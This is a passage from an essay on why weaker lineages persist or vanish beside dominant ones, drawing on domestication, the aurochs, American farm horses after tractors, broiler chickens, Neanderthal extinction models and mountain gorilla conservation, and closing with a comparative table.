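People domesticate cattle and horses by choosing which ones breed, whereas aphids house and feed *Buchnera* but do not seem to choose which of the bacteria reproduce. Domestication has made cattle extremely numerous, even though their wild ancestor is extinct. Horses and mules were also common on American farms until farmers bought tractors. Their numbers then fell by almost 90% in 40 years.

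### Three routes into domestication

It is easy to imagine that someone once caught a wild calf and decided to start a herd, but domestication rarely began with a plan. Larson and Fuller (2014), in *The Evolution of Animal Domestication*, reviewed the origins of more than 30 domestic animals. They used a scheme from Zeder's *Pathways to Animal Domestication* (2012), which has three routes:

- On the commensal route, animals came to human settlements for food waste, or for the smaller animals that fed on it. The tamer ones did best there, and people took control of their breeding only later. Dogs, cats and chickens came this way.
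- On the prey route, people hunted the animals first and began to manage the herds when game ran short. Sheep, goats and cattle came this way.
- On the directed route, people who already had domestic animals set out to tame another species for a purpose. They brought in horses, donkeys and camels largely for transport.

People in the Near East domesticated cattle between about 10,500 and 10,000 years ago. Bones show that by the end of this period they were killing mainly the young males of several species and letting females live to breed. At Sha'ar Hagolan in Israel, people had severely overhunted cattle and pigs before they domesticated them. Larson and Fuller infer that people were trying to secure a shrinking supply of meat, and that each step towards fuller control followed from the one before. Calmer animals would have been easier to manage at every step, so herds became more docile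 whether or not anyone intended it.

Usefulness was not enough to get a species domesticated. Gazelle hunters in the Near East also spared breeding females, but gazelles never became domestic, and neither did zebras. Larson and Fuller think these animals lacked traits that domestication requires. A species that has those traits may need very few founders. All the world's pet hamsters descend from one brother and sister taken from the Syrian Desert in 1930.

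### Who sets the terms?

Scholars disagree about who gained from domestication. Zeder describes one group who think people deliberately mastered the animals and another who think both sides benefited. A few argue that domestic species manipulated unwitting people into looking after them, and that this harmed human reproduction. *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept* traces the question "who domesticated whom" to David Rindos, who thought one could describe the evolution of crops equally well from the plants' side or the people's.

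It is surprisingly hard to show that people gained from domestication in evolutionary terms. *A universally applicable definition for domestication* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2025) points out that farming gave people more carbohydrates but also worse teeth and vitamin deficiencies. Measles most likely began as a cattle virus. Cattle gained more clearly, at least in numbers, because people feed them and protect them from predators.

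But a relationship can benefit both sides and still leave one of them in charge. *What is domestication?* (Purugganan, 2022) defines domestication as a specialized mutualism in which one species controls the fitness (reproductive success) of another to gain resources or services. A farmer decides how many cattle to keep, which of them breed and when each one dies. In the partnerships between legumes and rhizobia or between honeyguides and people, the weaker partner can live without the stronger one. A badly treated cow may give less milk, but it cannot move to another farmer. Rindos's symmetry therefore holds for reproductive success but not for control.

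Lord and colleagues object to defining domestication by human control, because people do not control many of the animals we call domestic. Between 76 and 83% of dogs, for example, live outside direct human control. Lord and colleagues would instead call a population domestic if it cannot sustain itself outside an environment created by people. This definition covers house sparrows as well as dairy cows.

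This is a good definition of dependence, but it doesn't separate populations that people breed from those that only depend on human surroundings, and the difference matters for persistence. A population that only depends on human surroundings can shrink because of changes that nobody aimed at it, as city sparrows did when the horses whose grain they ate disappeared. Farm cattle and horses can also decline because breeders decide to produce fewer of them, so the narrower definition suits them better.

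### Many cattle, no aurochs

Domestic mammals have done very well by total weight. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon et al., 2025) estimates that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as people and their domestic mammals combined. People and domestic mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes. The Weizmann Institute of Science's *Humanity Rises As Wildlife Recedes* reports that wild mammals have fallen to about 60 million tonnes, while the weight of domestic mammals has grown by about 400%.

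Published ratios of domestic to wild mammals by weight differ mostly because some include whales. The Weizmann Institute of Science's *The Weight of Responsibility* describes a 2023 census by the same group, in which cattle and other domestic mammals outweighed wild land mammals by 30 to 1. Nautilus' *Humans Have Upended the World's Balance of Mammals* gives a ratio of only about 10 to 1 because it also counts marine mammals. The estimates for the 1850s are less certain than the modern ones because they rely on limited data.

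Bar-On and colleagues estimated in 2018 that the total weight of large land mammals, including people, is more than four times what it was before many of the largest species died out in prehistory. According to *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies*, the prehistoric figure is very uncertain, and many media reports ignored this. If the estimate is even roughly right, farming has replaced wild animals with livestock and also raised the total weight of large mammals that the land supports. Most of the added weight is people and the species they breed.

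The aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, did not share in this growth. It was a large ox, up to 1.8 metres tall at the shoulder, that once lived from western Europe and North Africa to East Asia. Hunting and habitat loss gradually reduced its range. The last confirmed aurochs, a female, died in the Jaktorów forest in Poland in 1627.

Cattle and aurochs were so closely related that they could interbreed, yet cattle flourished while humans wiped out the aurochs. Domestication seems to have protected cattle by changing what people gained from them. A hunter got nothing from an aurochs until it was dead, and if he spared it, another hunter might kill it. A farmer who owned a cow had good reason to keep it alive until it had calved.

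The aurochs lineage survives only if its domestic descendants count as part of it. After domestication, some wild aurochs also bred with cattle, and *The genomic legacy of aurochs hybridisation in ancient and modern Iberian cattle* reports that aurochs genes survive in modern Iberian breeds, including one bred for bullfighting for centuries. But no aurochs live in the wild any more, and people decide which of their descendants reproduce.

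### What breeding changed

The clearest change in domestic animals is that they are more docile. In the 1950s, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began an experiment with captive silver foxes. He put a hand into each cage and bred only from the foxes that reacted least aggressively. Over forty years the foxes became tame, and some also developed piebald coats, drooping ears, upturned tails and shorter snouts, although Belyaev had not selected for these traits.

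Many domestic species have similar traits, which biologists call the domestication syndrome. *Neural crest cell genes and the domestication syndrome* sets out a popular explanation based on neural crest cells. These cells appear in the early embryo and later form parts of the face, the pigment cells and the adrenal glands, which release stress hormones. If breeding for tameness favours animals with altered neural crest cells, it could change their coats and faces as a side effect.

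Researchers dispute both the neural crest explanation and the syndrome itself. Johnsson, Henriksen and Wright (2021), in *The neural crest cell hypothesis*, argue that neural crest cells do not provide a unified explanation. Gleeson and Wilson (2023), in *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome*, accept that domestic animals share some changes but attribute them mainly to the disruption of wild patterns of reproduction. For instance, a male no longer has to win fights to find a mate if a farmer chooses one for him. Lord and colleagues doubt that the syndrome is a useful idea. They also point out that using it to decide which animals are domestic is circular, because researchers must already know which populations are domestic to work out what they have in common.

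Domestic animals also tend to have smaller brains. The Cattle Range's *Domesticated cows have significantly smaller brains than bullfighting cattle* (2021) describes a comparison of cattle with aurochs. Dairy cows, which have the closest contact with people, had brains 30.6% smaller on average than aurochs. The reduction in fighting cattle was about half as large. This suggests that the intensity of taming matters, although breeds differ in many other ways.

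How much domestication shrinks the brain is uncertain in other species. *How domestication, feralization and experience-dependent plasticity affect brain size variation* measured the inside of 92 pig and wild boar skulls and found that pigs' brains were 18% smaller than wild boars', whereas earlier work had suggested 30–40%. Pigs that had gone wild in Australia had not regained the lost volume. Neither comparison shows that the domestic animals are less able to learn or solve problems, since both measured only size.

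Domesticated species vary much more in their dependence on people than in their docility. House cats rarely live far from people. Lord and colleagues cite a survey of a Mediterranean forest with scattered farms, where 4,000 nights of camera recording found cats only at farms still in use. Pigs, goats, donkeys and horses, however, have formed large free-living populations that persist despite efforts to cull or sterilize them. Free-living pigs cause an estimated $800 million of damage a year in the United States alone. Domestication can therefore leave a species able to return to independent life, which *Buchnera* can no longer do.

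### Horses and tractors

Horses show what can happen to a domestic animal when people find a substitute for its work. Counts that exclude mules, such as the one in *1938* (The Twentieth Century, 2013), show horses on American farms peaking at 21.4 million in 1915. The combined number of horses and mules was close to its peak in 1920. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959), written for the US Department of Agriculture, traces the decline after that. The last column below converts its figures into an average yearly rate.

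| Year | Horses and mules on US farms | Average fall per year since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | Almost 26 million | – |
| 1940 | 14.5 million | 2.9% |
| 1950 | 7.8 million | 6.0% |
| 1958 | 3.3 million | 10.0% |

By 1960 just over 3 million remained, according to Cowboy Way's *Horse and Mule Population In The USA*.

Ford released the Model T in 1908, and city families with a car had no need of a horse, according to Kentucky Equine Research's *Changes in the Horse Industry*. Yet the total number of horses, ponies and mules kept rising for another twelve years, presumably because most of them worked on farms. Ford built its first tractor in 1917. Southeast AgNet (2026) reports that American farms had about 246,000 tractors in 1920 and 4.69 million in 1954, when the farm census counted only 4.1 million horses and mules.

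Tractors were faster than horses and cheaper to run. Csorba cites a 1943 study in the South in which replacing mules with a tractor cut the operating cost of some tasks by up to half. The horses still pulled a plough as well as before, whereas the rhizobia in Michigan's fertilized plots supplied less nitrogen once the plants had another source.

### Fewer foals

Farmers seem to have replaced the 22 million horses and mules mostly by letting them grow old and breeding fewer young ones, rather than by getting rid of them. Direct records of births are hard to find, but a rough calculation supports this. Suppose that 6% of the animals died each year, which means an average life of about 17 years. If farmers had stopped breeding altogether in 1920, almost 26 million animals would have fallen to about 7.5 million by 1940, but 14.5 million were left. Births at about half the rate needed to replace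 the dead would produce that result without any extra slaughter.

Horse prices also fell, as one would expect if farmers wanted fewer horses. The average horse on a farm was worth about $106 in 1910–14 and $84 at the start of 1939. If disease or a shortage of breeding stock had reduced their numbers, horses should have become more expensive.

Slaughter contributed more to the decline later. In the 1950s the population fell by about 10% a year, faster than natural deaths alone would explain unless the remaining animals were very old. Csorba reports that federally inspected plants killed 357,000 horses and mules for animal food, mostly for dogs and cats, in 1952, the peak year. The number killed this way equalled 6% of the year's fall in population in 1940, and between 40 and 50% for most of the 1950s.

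Mules depended on breeders even more than horses did. Wild horses can sustain a herd by themselves, as those in southern Texas once did. A mule, however, is the offspring of a male donkey and a female horse and is almost always sterile, so people must cross the two species to produce each new generation. According to HistoryNet, this is one reason mule numbers fell so sharply after 1925.

Some horses and mules kept working on farms where a tractor was not worth its price. By the late 1950s they were most common in the South, where labour was cheap and many farmers grew only a few acres of cotton or tobacco. These farms were a kind of refuge, but not a very good one. In 1956 about a third of American farms still used a horse or mule for at least a day's work, but two thirds of those used them for less than ten days in the year. Csorba expected numbers to fall further as small farms merged.

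Instead, horses recovered because people wanted them for other purposes, now mainly riding, sport and company. Cowboy Way gives an estimate of about 10.3 million horses, excluding mules, but this is only a rough guide because it is undated and comes from a hobby site. It is less than half the 1915 peak, in a country that now has about three times as many people. Horses were never close to extinction, since no substitute removed every reason to keep them, but their numbers have followed demand, first down and then partway back up.

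### Numbers and welfare

Reproductive success doesn't measure how well an animal lives. The chicken is probably the clearest example. Its wild ancestor, the red junglefowl, came to feed around rice farms, and more than 500 years passed before people regularly ate it. About 27 billion poultry are now alive at any time, most of them broilers (chickens raised for meat). *Utilizing Flaxseed as an Antimicrobial Alternative in Chickens* also reports that producers slaughter more than 70 billion birds a year, which exceeds the estimated number of wild birds in the world.

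Broilers have become heavier as well as more numerous. *The broiler chicken as a signal of a human reconfigured biosphere* (Bennett, Thomas and colleagues, 2018) reports that their body mass has increased by up to five times since the middle of the twentieth century. Farmers usually slaughter them at five to seven weeks old. Their breast and leg muscles grow so quickly that the heart and lungs are small for the size of the body, and many of the birds become lame. They also survive poorly when kept longer. In one study that the paper cites, raising the slaughter age from five weeks to nine increased the death rate sevenfold.

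Almost all of these birds die young without reproducing. American companies raised more than 9.4 billion broilers in 2022, according to *Sources, Transmission, and Control of Salmonella in Vertically Integrated Broiler Chicken Production*, and the same companies typically run the breeding flocks, hatcheries and slaughterhouses. *The 'sustainability gap' of US broiler chicken production* estimates that about 98 million hens enter the breeding flock each year, or roughly one for every hundred broilers. The lineage flourishes through this small breeding group.

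Breeders could instead choose slower-growing chickens, which the same study examines. These birds might have better lives but would take longer to reach market weight. Unless people ate less chicken, farms would need to keep more birds at any time and use more land to feed them. How well broilers live therefore depends on what buyers and farmers are willing to give up for them, and the size of the broiler population gives neither group a reason to give up anything.

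The decline of American horses also shows that a population's size doesn't measure how well its members live. The horse population shrank by millions, mostly because fewer horses were born, and a fall in births need not make life worse for the horses already alive. Some were made into pet food, but others spent their last years on farms that hardly worked them. The chicken population began its enormous growth during the same decades, but it would be hard to argue from those numbers that the chickens were better off.

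## Close relatives of a dominant species: Neanderthals and mountain gorillas

Neanderthals and mountain gorillas are close relatives of modern humans that people never bred for food or work. Neanderthals needed much the same food, land and shelter as modern humans, and disappeared within several thousand years of modern humans settling in Europe. Mountain gorillas eat leaves and stems that people mostly do not want, but people want the land where these plants grow. The gorillas' numbers fell for decades, then rose once people began protecting them intensively.

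### When the two species met

Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia from at least 430,000 years ago. Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues (2026), in *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe*, found that Neanderthals and modern humans overlapped in north-western Europe from around 47,000 years ago, and dated the Neanderthals' disappearance to around 40,000 years ago. The two species had met much earlier in the Near East, which modern humans entered several times.

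Some Neanderthals may have survived longer in southern Iberia. *Regional impacts of climate change and its relevance to human evolution* dates the last of them to about 36,000 years ago and notes that modern humans had not yet settled there, which would make the region a refuge. But *Comparing fitness and drift explanations of Neanderthal replacement* (2018) describes newer research that attributes the youngest Iberian dates to contamination with modern carbon and revises them to about 41,000 years ago.

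Banks, d'Errico and colleagues (2008), in *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion*, combined data from archaeological sites with climate simulations and found that Neanderthals and modern humans used similar niches. In the competition equations, a weaker lineage is least able to survive when its niche is similar to its competitor's.

### Competition through culture

*An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans* (Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki, 2016) added culture to those equations. In this model, a species with more culture, such as a larger set of tools, has a higher carrying capacity, and a larger population produces more innovations. Because of this feedback, a species can settle at a small population with little culture or a large one with a lot, even if its members are equally intelligent in both cases.

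Wakano, Gilpin and colleagues (2018), in *Ecocultural range-expansion scenarios for the replacement or assimilation of Neanderthals*, examined a version in which the two species are identical except for the level each has reached. Let M_L be the lower carrying capacity, M_H the higher one and b the effect of each species on the other. Neanderthals at the lower level cannot persist beside modern humans at the higher level if

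b > M_L / M_H

This is the invasion condition from the Lotka–Volterra equations, except that culture sets the carrying capacities. If more culture doubles the carrying capacity, Neanderthals disappear when the competition coefficient b is above one half. For two species that live in nearly the same way, b would be well above that.

In the model, a small group of newcomers could displace a larger resident population without being more intelligent. This was more likely when populations grew faster than culture changed, presumably because the residents had less time to catch up. Wakano and colleagues also found that modern humans could spread in two waves. The first was sparse and had few skilled toolmakers, so Neanderthals could live beside it for a long time. It would also have left little for archaeologists to find. A second wave could follow where modern humans reached the higher level of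 culture.

However, the model assumes that modern humans had a cultural lead without testing this. Currie and Meneganzin (2022), in *Not by demography alone*, point to ornaments and other symbolic behaviour at Neanderthal sites that predate the arrival of modern humans. Anything else that raised modern humans' carrying capacity, such as a broader diet, would have much the same effect, so the model cannot show that culture was the advantage that mattered.

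Simulations suggest that climate alone is unlikely to have caused the Neanderthals' extinction. SelfAwarePatterns' *Maybe we wiped Neanderthals out after all* (2020) summarizes one in which competition caused the extinction, while abrupt climate change and interbreeding made little difference. *What 15,520 simulations say about Neanderthal extinction* describes a 2026 study in which climate rarely drove Neanderthals extinct unless the modern human population grew large. These results depend on how strongly the modellers made the species compete, but Neanderthals had also survived several hundred thousand years of climate swings before modern humans arrived.

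### Chance and migration

Modern humans may not have needed any advantage to replace Neanderthals. Kolodny and Feldman (2017), in *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*, modelled a Europe with room for a fixed number of bands, all of them Neanderthal at first. At each step, one band dies out at random and a copy of another band takes its territory, regardless of species. Occasionally a modern human band from Africa has a chance to take the empty territory instead.

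If bands migrate only out of Africa, modern humans always replace Neanderthals eventually, because more modern humans can arrive if those in Europe die out, while there are no Neanderthals elsewhere to do the same. If bands migrate in both directions at the same rate, the species from the larger region is favoured, with odds roughly equal to the square of the ratio between the two populations. With twice as many bands in Africa as in Europe, the odds would be about four to one in favour of modern humans.

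Kolodny and Feldman then tested whether chance could have eliminated the Neanderthals within 12,000 years, the period they assumed the two species overlapped. For 5,000 people living in bands of 50, they could reject chance only if each territory changed hands less often than about once every 500 years. They also calculated that a slight advantage for either species would have had little effect in populations this small.

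The model gives neither group an advantage, but they still compete, because each band that takes a territory keeps another band out. It also leaves out interbreeding. Many of the random runs look like a steady advance by modern humans, so it is hard to tell afterwards whether Neanderthals were replaced by chance or because modern humans were superior. An early rise in modern human numbers followed by a fall would favour chance, and some of the first modern humans in Europe seem to have left no descendants there. But *Comparing fitness and drift explanations of Neanderthal replacement* simulated both processes and found that an advantage for modern humans fits the evidence better.

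### Small numbers and inbreeding

*Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity* (Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues, 2019) simulated Neanderthal populations without modern humans. The team used software designed for endangered animals, gave Neanderthals the birth and death rates of recent hunter-gatherers, and simulated populations of 50 to 5,000 people over 10,000 years. With modern human levels of harmful mutations, inbreeding alone endangered only the populations of 50.

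The Allee effect, which may also have emptied some neighbourhoods of sparrows, was more dangerous. People in a small, scattered population may struggle to find mates, so fewer women give birth each year. The model expresses this as

E = p₀N / (N + A)

Here E is the share of women who give birth in a year, p₀ is that share without the effect, N is the population size and A is the effect's strength. Vaesen and colleagues set p₀ at 0.33, or one birth every three years. With a starting population of 1,000, the population died out in all ten simulations once A reached 301. That value of A lowers E to about 0.25, or one birth every four years, which is within the normal range for living hunter-gatherers.

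Even a small drop in survival can wipe out such slow-breeding populations. *Living on the edge* found that a drop of less than 1.5% in survival among the youngest children would be enough to make Neanderthals die out within 2,000 years.

Nobody has measured A for Neanderthals, though, so the model shows only that small numbers could have been enough to cause their extinction. The model also has trouble explaining the timing. Neanderthal populations had been small for about 400,000 years, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if they had died out from small numbers alone just as modern humans arrived. Vaesen and colleagues suggest that modern human bands settled between Neanderthal groups and cut them off from one another. If so, small numbers made the Neanderthals vulnerable, but modern humans helped cause their extinction.

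New DNA evidence further weakens the case for inbreeding. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues studied 27 Neanderthals from Belgium and France who lived less than about 52,500 years ago. They found none of the signs of mating between close relatives that earlier studies had found in Siberia, at the eastern edge of the Neanderthals' range. Harmful mutations had not built up over time either. Benjamin Peter, a team member, told Day (2026), in *The Neanderthal extinction mystery just got even stranger*, that this population "does not seem to be dying out". Bossoms Mesa was more cautious, telling Cockerill (2026), in *Ancient DNA Reveals a Genetic Surprise in The Last Neanderthals*, that the results do not rule out that small numbers made the Neanderthals vulnerable.

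*Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* (Fotiadou, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) gives more reason for that caution. The researchers analysed mitochondrial DNA, which passes only from mother to child, and found that most late Neanderthals descended from a single population that began expanding from south-western France about 65,000 years ago. Their reconstruction also shows that the breeding population fell sharply before the extinction. The two studies are compatible, since a population can recover from a few founders, mix widely enough to avoid inbreeding and still be small.

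### Absorption by interbreeding

Neanderthals may also have disappeared partly by joining modern human groups. Li, Comi and colleagues looked for modern human DNA in Neanderthal genomes in *Recurrent gene flow between Neanderthals and modern humans* (2024). Modern humans were more genetically diverse, so a Neanderthal genome is unusually varied where it contains their DNA. The team estimated that 2.5% of a Neanderthal genome from Croatia and 3.7% of one from Siberia came from modern humans.

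This borrowed genetic variety had made the Neanderthal population look larger than it was, and correcting for it lowered the estimate by about 20%. Li and colleagues concluded that the evidence was consistent with a shrinking population that modern humans eventually absorbed. Joshua Akey, a team member, compared modern humans to "waves crashing on a beach" in Princeton University's *Princeton Geneticists are Rewriting the Narrative of Neanderthals and Other Ancient Humans*.

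In *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*, Amadei, Lin and Fattorini (2025) calculated how long interbreeding might take to replace Neanderthal DNA. They assumed that small numbers of modern humans repeatedly joined Neanderthal groups from a much larger population, and that neither species had an advantage. In their model, almost all the Neanderthals' DNA disappeared within 10,000 to 30,000 years. Such a small flow can matter because its effect compounds. If newcomers supply 1% of a group's genes in each generation, then after 400 generations (about 10,000 years) the original share is 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or roughly 2%.

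The Belgian and French Neanderthals are hard to reconcile with this version of absorption. If modern humans had been joining Neanderthal groups for thousands of years, the last Neanderthals should have had recent modern human ancestors, but Bossoms Mesa and colleagues found no evidence of any. Absorption could still have happened if Neanderthals or their mixed children joined modern human groups.

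Neanderthals could have left the small amount of their DNA found in living people whether they merged with modern humans or mostly died out. If modern humans outnumbered Neanderthals by 40 to one and the two populations merged completely, Neanderthals would have contributed about 2.4% of the combined DNA. A few mixed families could have left a similar share if most other Neanderthals died without descendants.

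### Can the explanations be separated?

*An emerging consensus in palaeoanthropology* reports that many specialists now regard demography, meaning the size, structure and movement of populations, as the main cause of the Neanderthals' disappearance. Currie and Meneganzin object to treating demography as an alternative to competition or climate. Rivals and cold weather can both shrink a population by reducing births or causing earlier deaths. They also point out that a model can include population size without assuming that Neanderthals and modern humans were equally matched.

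This objection seems right, and it makes a combined explanation the most plausible. Neanderthals were few, and modern humans took territory they needed, had children with some groups and may have isolated others. The evidence does not show how much of this depended on modern humans being superior in any way. But the arrival of a more numerous species with the same needs probably made a difference, since Neanderthals had survived so much else.

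### What Neanderthal DNA preserves

Neanderthal DNA makes up 2–3% of the genomes of people outside Africa (Iasi, Ringbauer and Peter, 2021, *An Extended Admixture Pulse Model Reveals the Limitations to Human–Neandertal Introgression Dating*). Different people carry different pieces, so much more survives across the population than in any one person. In 2014, Benjamin Vernot and Joshua Akey recovered about a fifth of the Neanderthal genome from the DNA of 665 living people. Some of these pieces still affect traits such as skin, hair and resistance to disease.

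But no known living person has Neanderthal mitochondrial DNA or a Neanderthal Y chromosome, so the direct lines from mother to daughter and father to son have apparently ended. Natural selection has also removed many Neanderthal variants that were harmful in modern humans. Nobody today has mostly Neanderthal ancestry, and no community has passed down a Neanderthal language or way of life. Interbreeding preserved some Neanderthal genes and gave some Neanderthals living descendants, but Neanderthals did not survive as a separate lineage.

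### The loss of large mammals

Many other large mammals disappeared as modern humans spread. In a 2024 review, Jens-Christian Svenning and colleagues counted at least 161 species lost over the past 50,000 years, including mammoths and giant ground sloths. Of the 57 plant-eating species that weighed more than a tonne, only 11 survive. Climate alone explains this poorly, because many of these animals had survived earlier ice ages, the losses came at different times on different continents, and small species mostly escaped. Very large mammals breed slowly, so hunters could have caused extinctions by killing only a modest number each year. Some evidence does support climate as a cause. In a 2021 analysis, Mathew Stewart and colleagues found that large animals in North America declined with changes in temperature but not with growth in human numbers. On balance, the evidence now favours people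 as the main cause worldwide, mostly through hunting, with climate adding to the losses in some regions.

### The decline and recovery of mountain gorillas

Mountain gorillas live in two isolated forests. One covers the Virunga volcanoes, where Rwanda, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo meet, and the other is Bwindi-Sarambwe, on the border between Uganda and the Congo. Poachers killed some of the Virunga gorillas, and farmers cleared much of their habitat. Around 1969, Rwanda converted about 100 square kilometres of its national park to fields of pyrethrum, a flower used to make insecticide.

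Researchers have counted the Virunga gorillas for longer than almost any other apes. The most recent figure in the table, from *Ecological drivers of helminth infection patterns*, allows for animals that the survey teams missed.

| Year | Gorillas in the Virungas |
|---|---|
| 1960 | About 450 |
| 1981 | About 250 |
| 2003 | 380 |
| 2010 | 480 |
| 2015–16 | 639–669 |

A 2018 survey found another 459 gorillas in Bwindi-Sarambwe, which brought the total to 1,063 when added to the 604 that teams had counted in the Virungas. The Virunga population has grown to about two and a half times its lowest level, an impressive recovery for an animal that usually has one baby about every four years. People often describe the recovery as a rise from 250 to more than 1,000, but the 250 doesn't include the gorillas in Bwindi-Sarambwe.

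### Why they recovered

Researchers could compare Virunga gorillas that received different levels of protection. Some groups are habituated, meaning they have learned to tolerate people nearby. Staff visit these groups every day, remove snares and call vets when an animal is badly hurt or ill. Other groups live in the same parks, where rangers patrol against poachers, but get little individual attention.

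Robbins, Gray and colleagues (2011), in *Extreme Conservation Leads to Recovery of the Virunga Mountain Gorillas*, used records from 1967 to 2008 to compare habituated and unhabituated groups. Habituated groups grew 4.1% a year, while the others shrank 0.7%. Veterinary care could explain up to 40% of the difference, and better protection from poachers probably explained most of the rest. The gorillas were not assigned to these groups at random, and *Heterogeneity in patterns of helminth infections across populations of mountain gorillas* notes that habitat may also have affected their growth. Even so, the contrast suggests that ordinary patrols slowed the decline and that recovery required much closer care.

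Tourism helps pay for this. *Lack of Rule-Adherence During Mountain Gorilla Tourism Encounters* reports that Uganda introduced gorilla visits in 1993 and shares part of the permit income with nearby communities. Visitors to Bwindi increased from about 3,000 a year in the 1990s to more than 15,000 in 2011. The income gives governments and neighbours a reason to keep the gorillas, but visitors who come too close can infect them with human diseases.

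The gorillas also have little room to expand. *Social and ecological factors alter stress physiology of Virunga mountain gorillas* describes a habitat of 450 square kilometres, with a stone wall separating the forest from land where up to 1,000 people live per square kilometre. As the gorilla population has grown, encounters between groups have become up to six times as common in some areas, according to *Validating faecal glucocorticoid metabolite analysis in the Virunga mountain gorilla*. Fights during these encounters can kill adult males and infants.

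Crowding also makes disease more dangerous. *Projecting the impact of an ebola virus outbreak on endangered mountain gorillas* modelled an Ebola outbreak starting with one Virunga gorilla. In the model, fewer than 20% of the population survived the next 100 days. More than half could survive if vets vaccinated at least half of the habituated gorillas within three weeks of the first infection. The gorillas may therefore depend on people even more in an emergency than they do now.

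### Gorillas without the same protection

Grauer's gorillas, which belong to the same species as mountain gorillas, live farther west in the Congo. Andrew Plumptre and colleagues estimated in 2016 that their numbers had fallen from about 16,900 in the mid-1990s to 3,800. Further surveys raised the 3,800 estimate to about 6,800 in 2021, which would still be a loss of 60%. War had spread guns through the region and driven rangers out of the parks, and miners in remote camps hunted gorillas for meat.

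It is illegal to kill Grauer's gorillas or mountain gorillas, and international rules ban commercial trade in both. The main difference is how well people can enforce these laws. Grauer's gorillas range over a much larger area, where armed groups have often had more control than the government, and few live in groups that staff visit every day. Mountain gorillas have also lived through wars, but their forests are small enough for rangers to watch closely, and tourism gives three governments a financial interest in them.

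### Deliberate protection

Tourism has made mountain gorillas useful to people, so their survival is partly a case of mutualism. But conservationists were guarding them before tourism brought in much money, and many donors will never see a gorilla. Deliberate protection is therefore a sixth way for a weaker lineage to last. Members of the dominant species choose to limit the harm that they and others do to it. This restraint lowers a_ws in the competition equations, even if both species could use the same land. People protect gorillas mainly from other people, unlike red squirrels, which they protect mainly from another animal.

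This mechanism depends on the dominant species' values and on institutions that can act on them for decades. Grauer's gorillas show that values and laws achieve little when nobody can enforce them. Mountain gorillas have had the support of both values and institutions, but it came late. By 1981, the Virunga population had fallen by more than 40% in about twenty years, and farms already covered much of the land the gorillas would need in order to spread.

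## What decided whether the weaker lineage stayed

What happened to mountain gorillas and Grauer's gorillas depended mainly on how people treated them. In most of the other cases too, the fate of the weaker lineage depended heavily on what the dominant one needed and did. Four questions cover most of this:

- Does the dominant lineage need something from the weaker one?
- Can it get a substitute?
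- Does its growth take what the weaker one lives on?
- Who controls the weaker one's reproduction?

| Weaker lineage (dominant one) | Needed for | Substitute | Does growth take its living? | Who controls its reproduction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Paramecium caudatum* (*P. aurelia*) | Nothing | – | Yes | Itself | Died out |
| *P. caudatum* (*P. bursaria*) | Nothing | – | Partly | Itself | Survived |
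| Cyclostomes (cheilostomes) | Nothing | – | Partly | Themselves | Outnumbered, but still widespread |
| Red squirrels (grey squirrels) | Nothing | – | Yes, but less in conifers | Themselves | Survive mostly in refuges |
| Rhizobia (legumes) | Nitrogen | Fertilizer | No | Themselves, within limits set by the plant | Survive, but less useful where people fertilize |
| Arbuscular fungi (plants) | Phosphorus | Other fungi, special roots | No | Themselves | Most plant lineages kept them |
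| Honeyguides (people) | Finding honey | Hives, sugar | No | Themselves | Survive, with fewer human partners |
| House mice (people) | Nothing | – | No, usually adds to it | Themselves | Spread widely, but died out on St Kilda |
| House sparrows (people) | Nothing | – | No, but new habits did | Themselves | Repeated declines |
| Black rats (people) | Nothing | – | No, usually adds to it | Themselves | Declined after Rome, recovered, declined again |
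| *Buchnera* (aphids) | Amino acids | Occasionally other bacteria | No | Partly the aphid | About 150 million years so far |
| *Hodgkinia* (cicadas) | Amino acids, vitamins | Fungi | No | Partly the cicada | Absent from 15 of 24 Japanese species |
| Mitochondria (host cells) | Energy | Almost never | No | Mostly the host | Over a billion years so far |
| Cattle (people) | Meat, milk, work | Only in part | No, people feed them | People | Extremely numerous |
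| Aurochs (people) | Meat | Cattle | Yes | Themselves | Extinct since 1627 |
| American farm horses (people) | Work | Tractors | No | People | Fell by almost 90%, then partly recovered |
| Neanderthals (modern humans) | Nothing | – | Yes | Themselves | Extinct, apart from some DNA |
| Mountain gorillas (people) | Little, until tourism | Other income | Yes | Themselves | Fell, then recovered under protection |
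| Grauer's gorillas (people) | Meat | Other food | Yes | Themselves | Fell by about 60% |

### The pattern and its exceptions

The best single guide to whether a weaker lineage survives is whether the dominant lineage's growth takes what the weaker one lives on. *P. caudatum* and the Neanderthals each faced a competitor that lived in nearly the same way and didn't need them, and both disappeared. *P. caudatum* survived when its competitor was the less similar *P. bursaria*. The competition equations represent this difference as a high or low a_ws.

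When the dominant lineage needs something from the weaker one, the weaker one's survival depends more on whether the dominant lineage can get that thing elsewhere. *Hodgkinia* and mitochondria both became essential to their hosts, but fungi replaced *Hodgkinia* in many cicadas, while almost nothing has replaced mitochondria.

Human control over a population's breeding is a poor predictor of its survival. People control the breeding of both cattle and horses, yet cattle multiplied while most American farm horses disappeared. Control mainly affects how closely a population follows demand. Farmers can stop breeding mules at any time, but they have never managed to get rid of house mice, whose breeding they don't control.

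The four questions leave out whether the weaker lineage can live without the dominant one. Honeyguides and many rhizobia can, but the St Kilda house mouse apparently could not.

Usefulness to the stronger lineage doesn't explain every case. Cyclostomes have survived even though cheilostomes don't need them and regularly grow over them, apparently because cyclostomes settle early and many of their contests with cheilostomes end in draws. The aurochs was useful to people but died out because hunters gained little by sparing it, which suggests that usefulness protects a lineage only if someone gains from keeping it alive.

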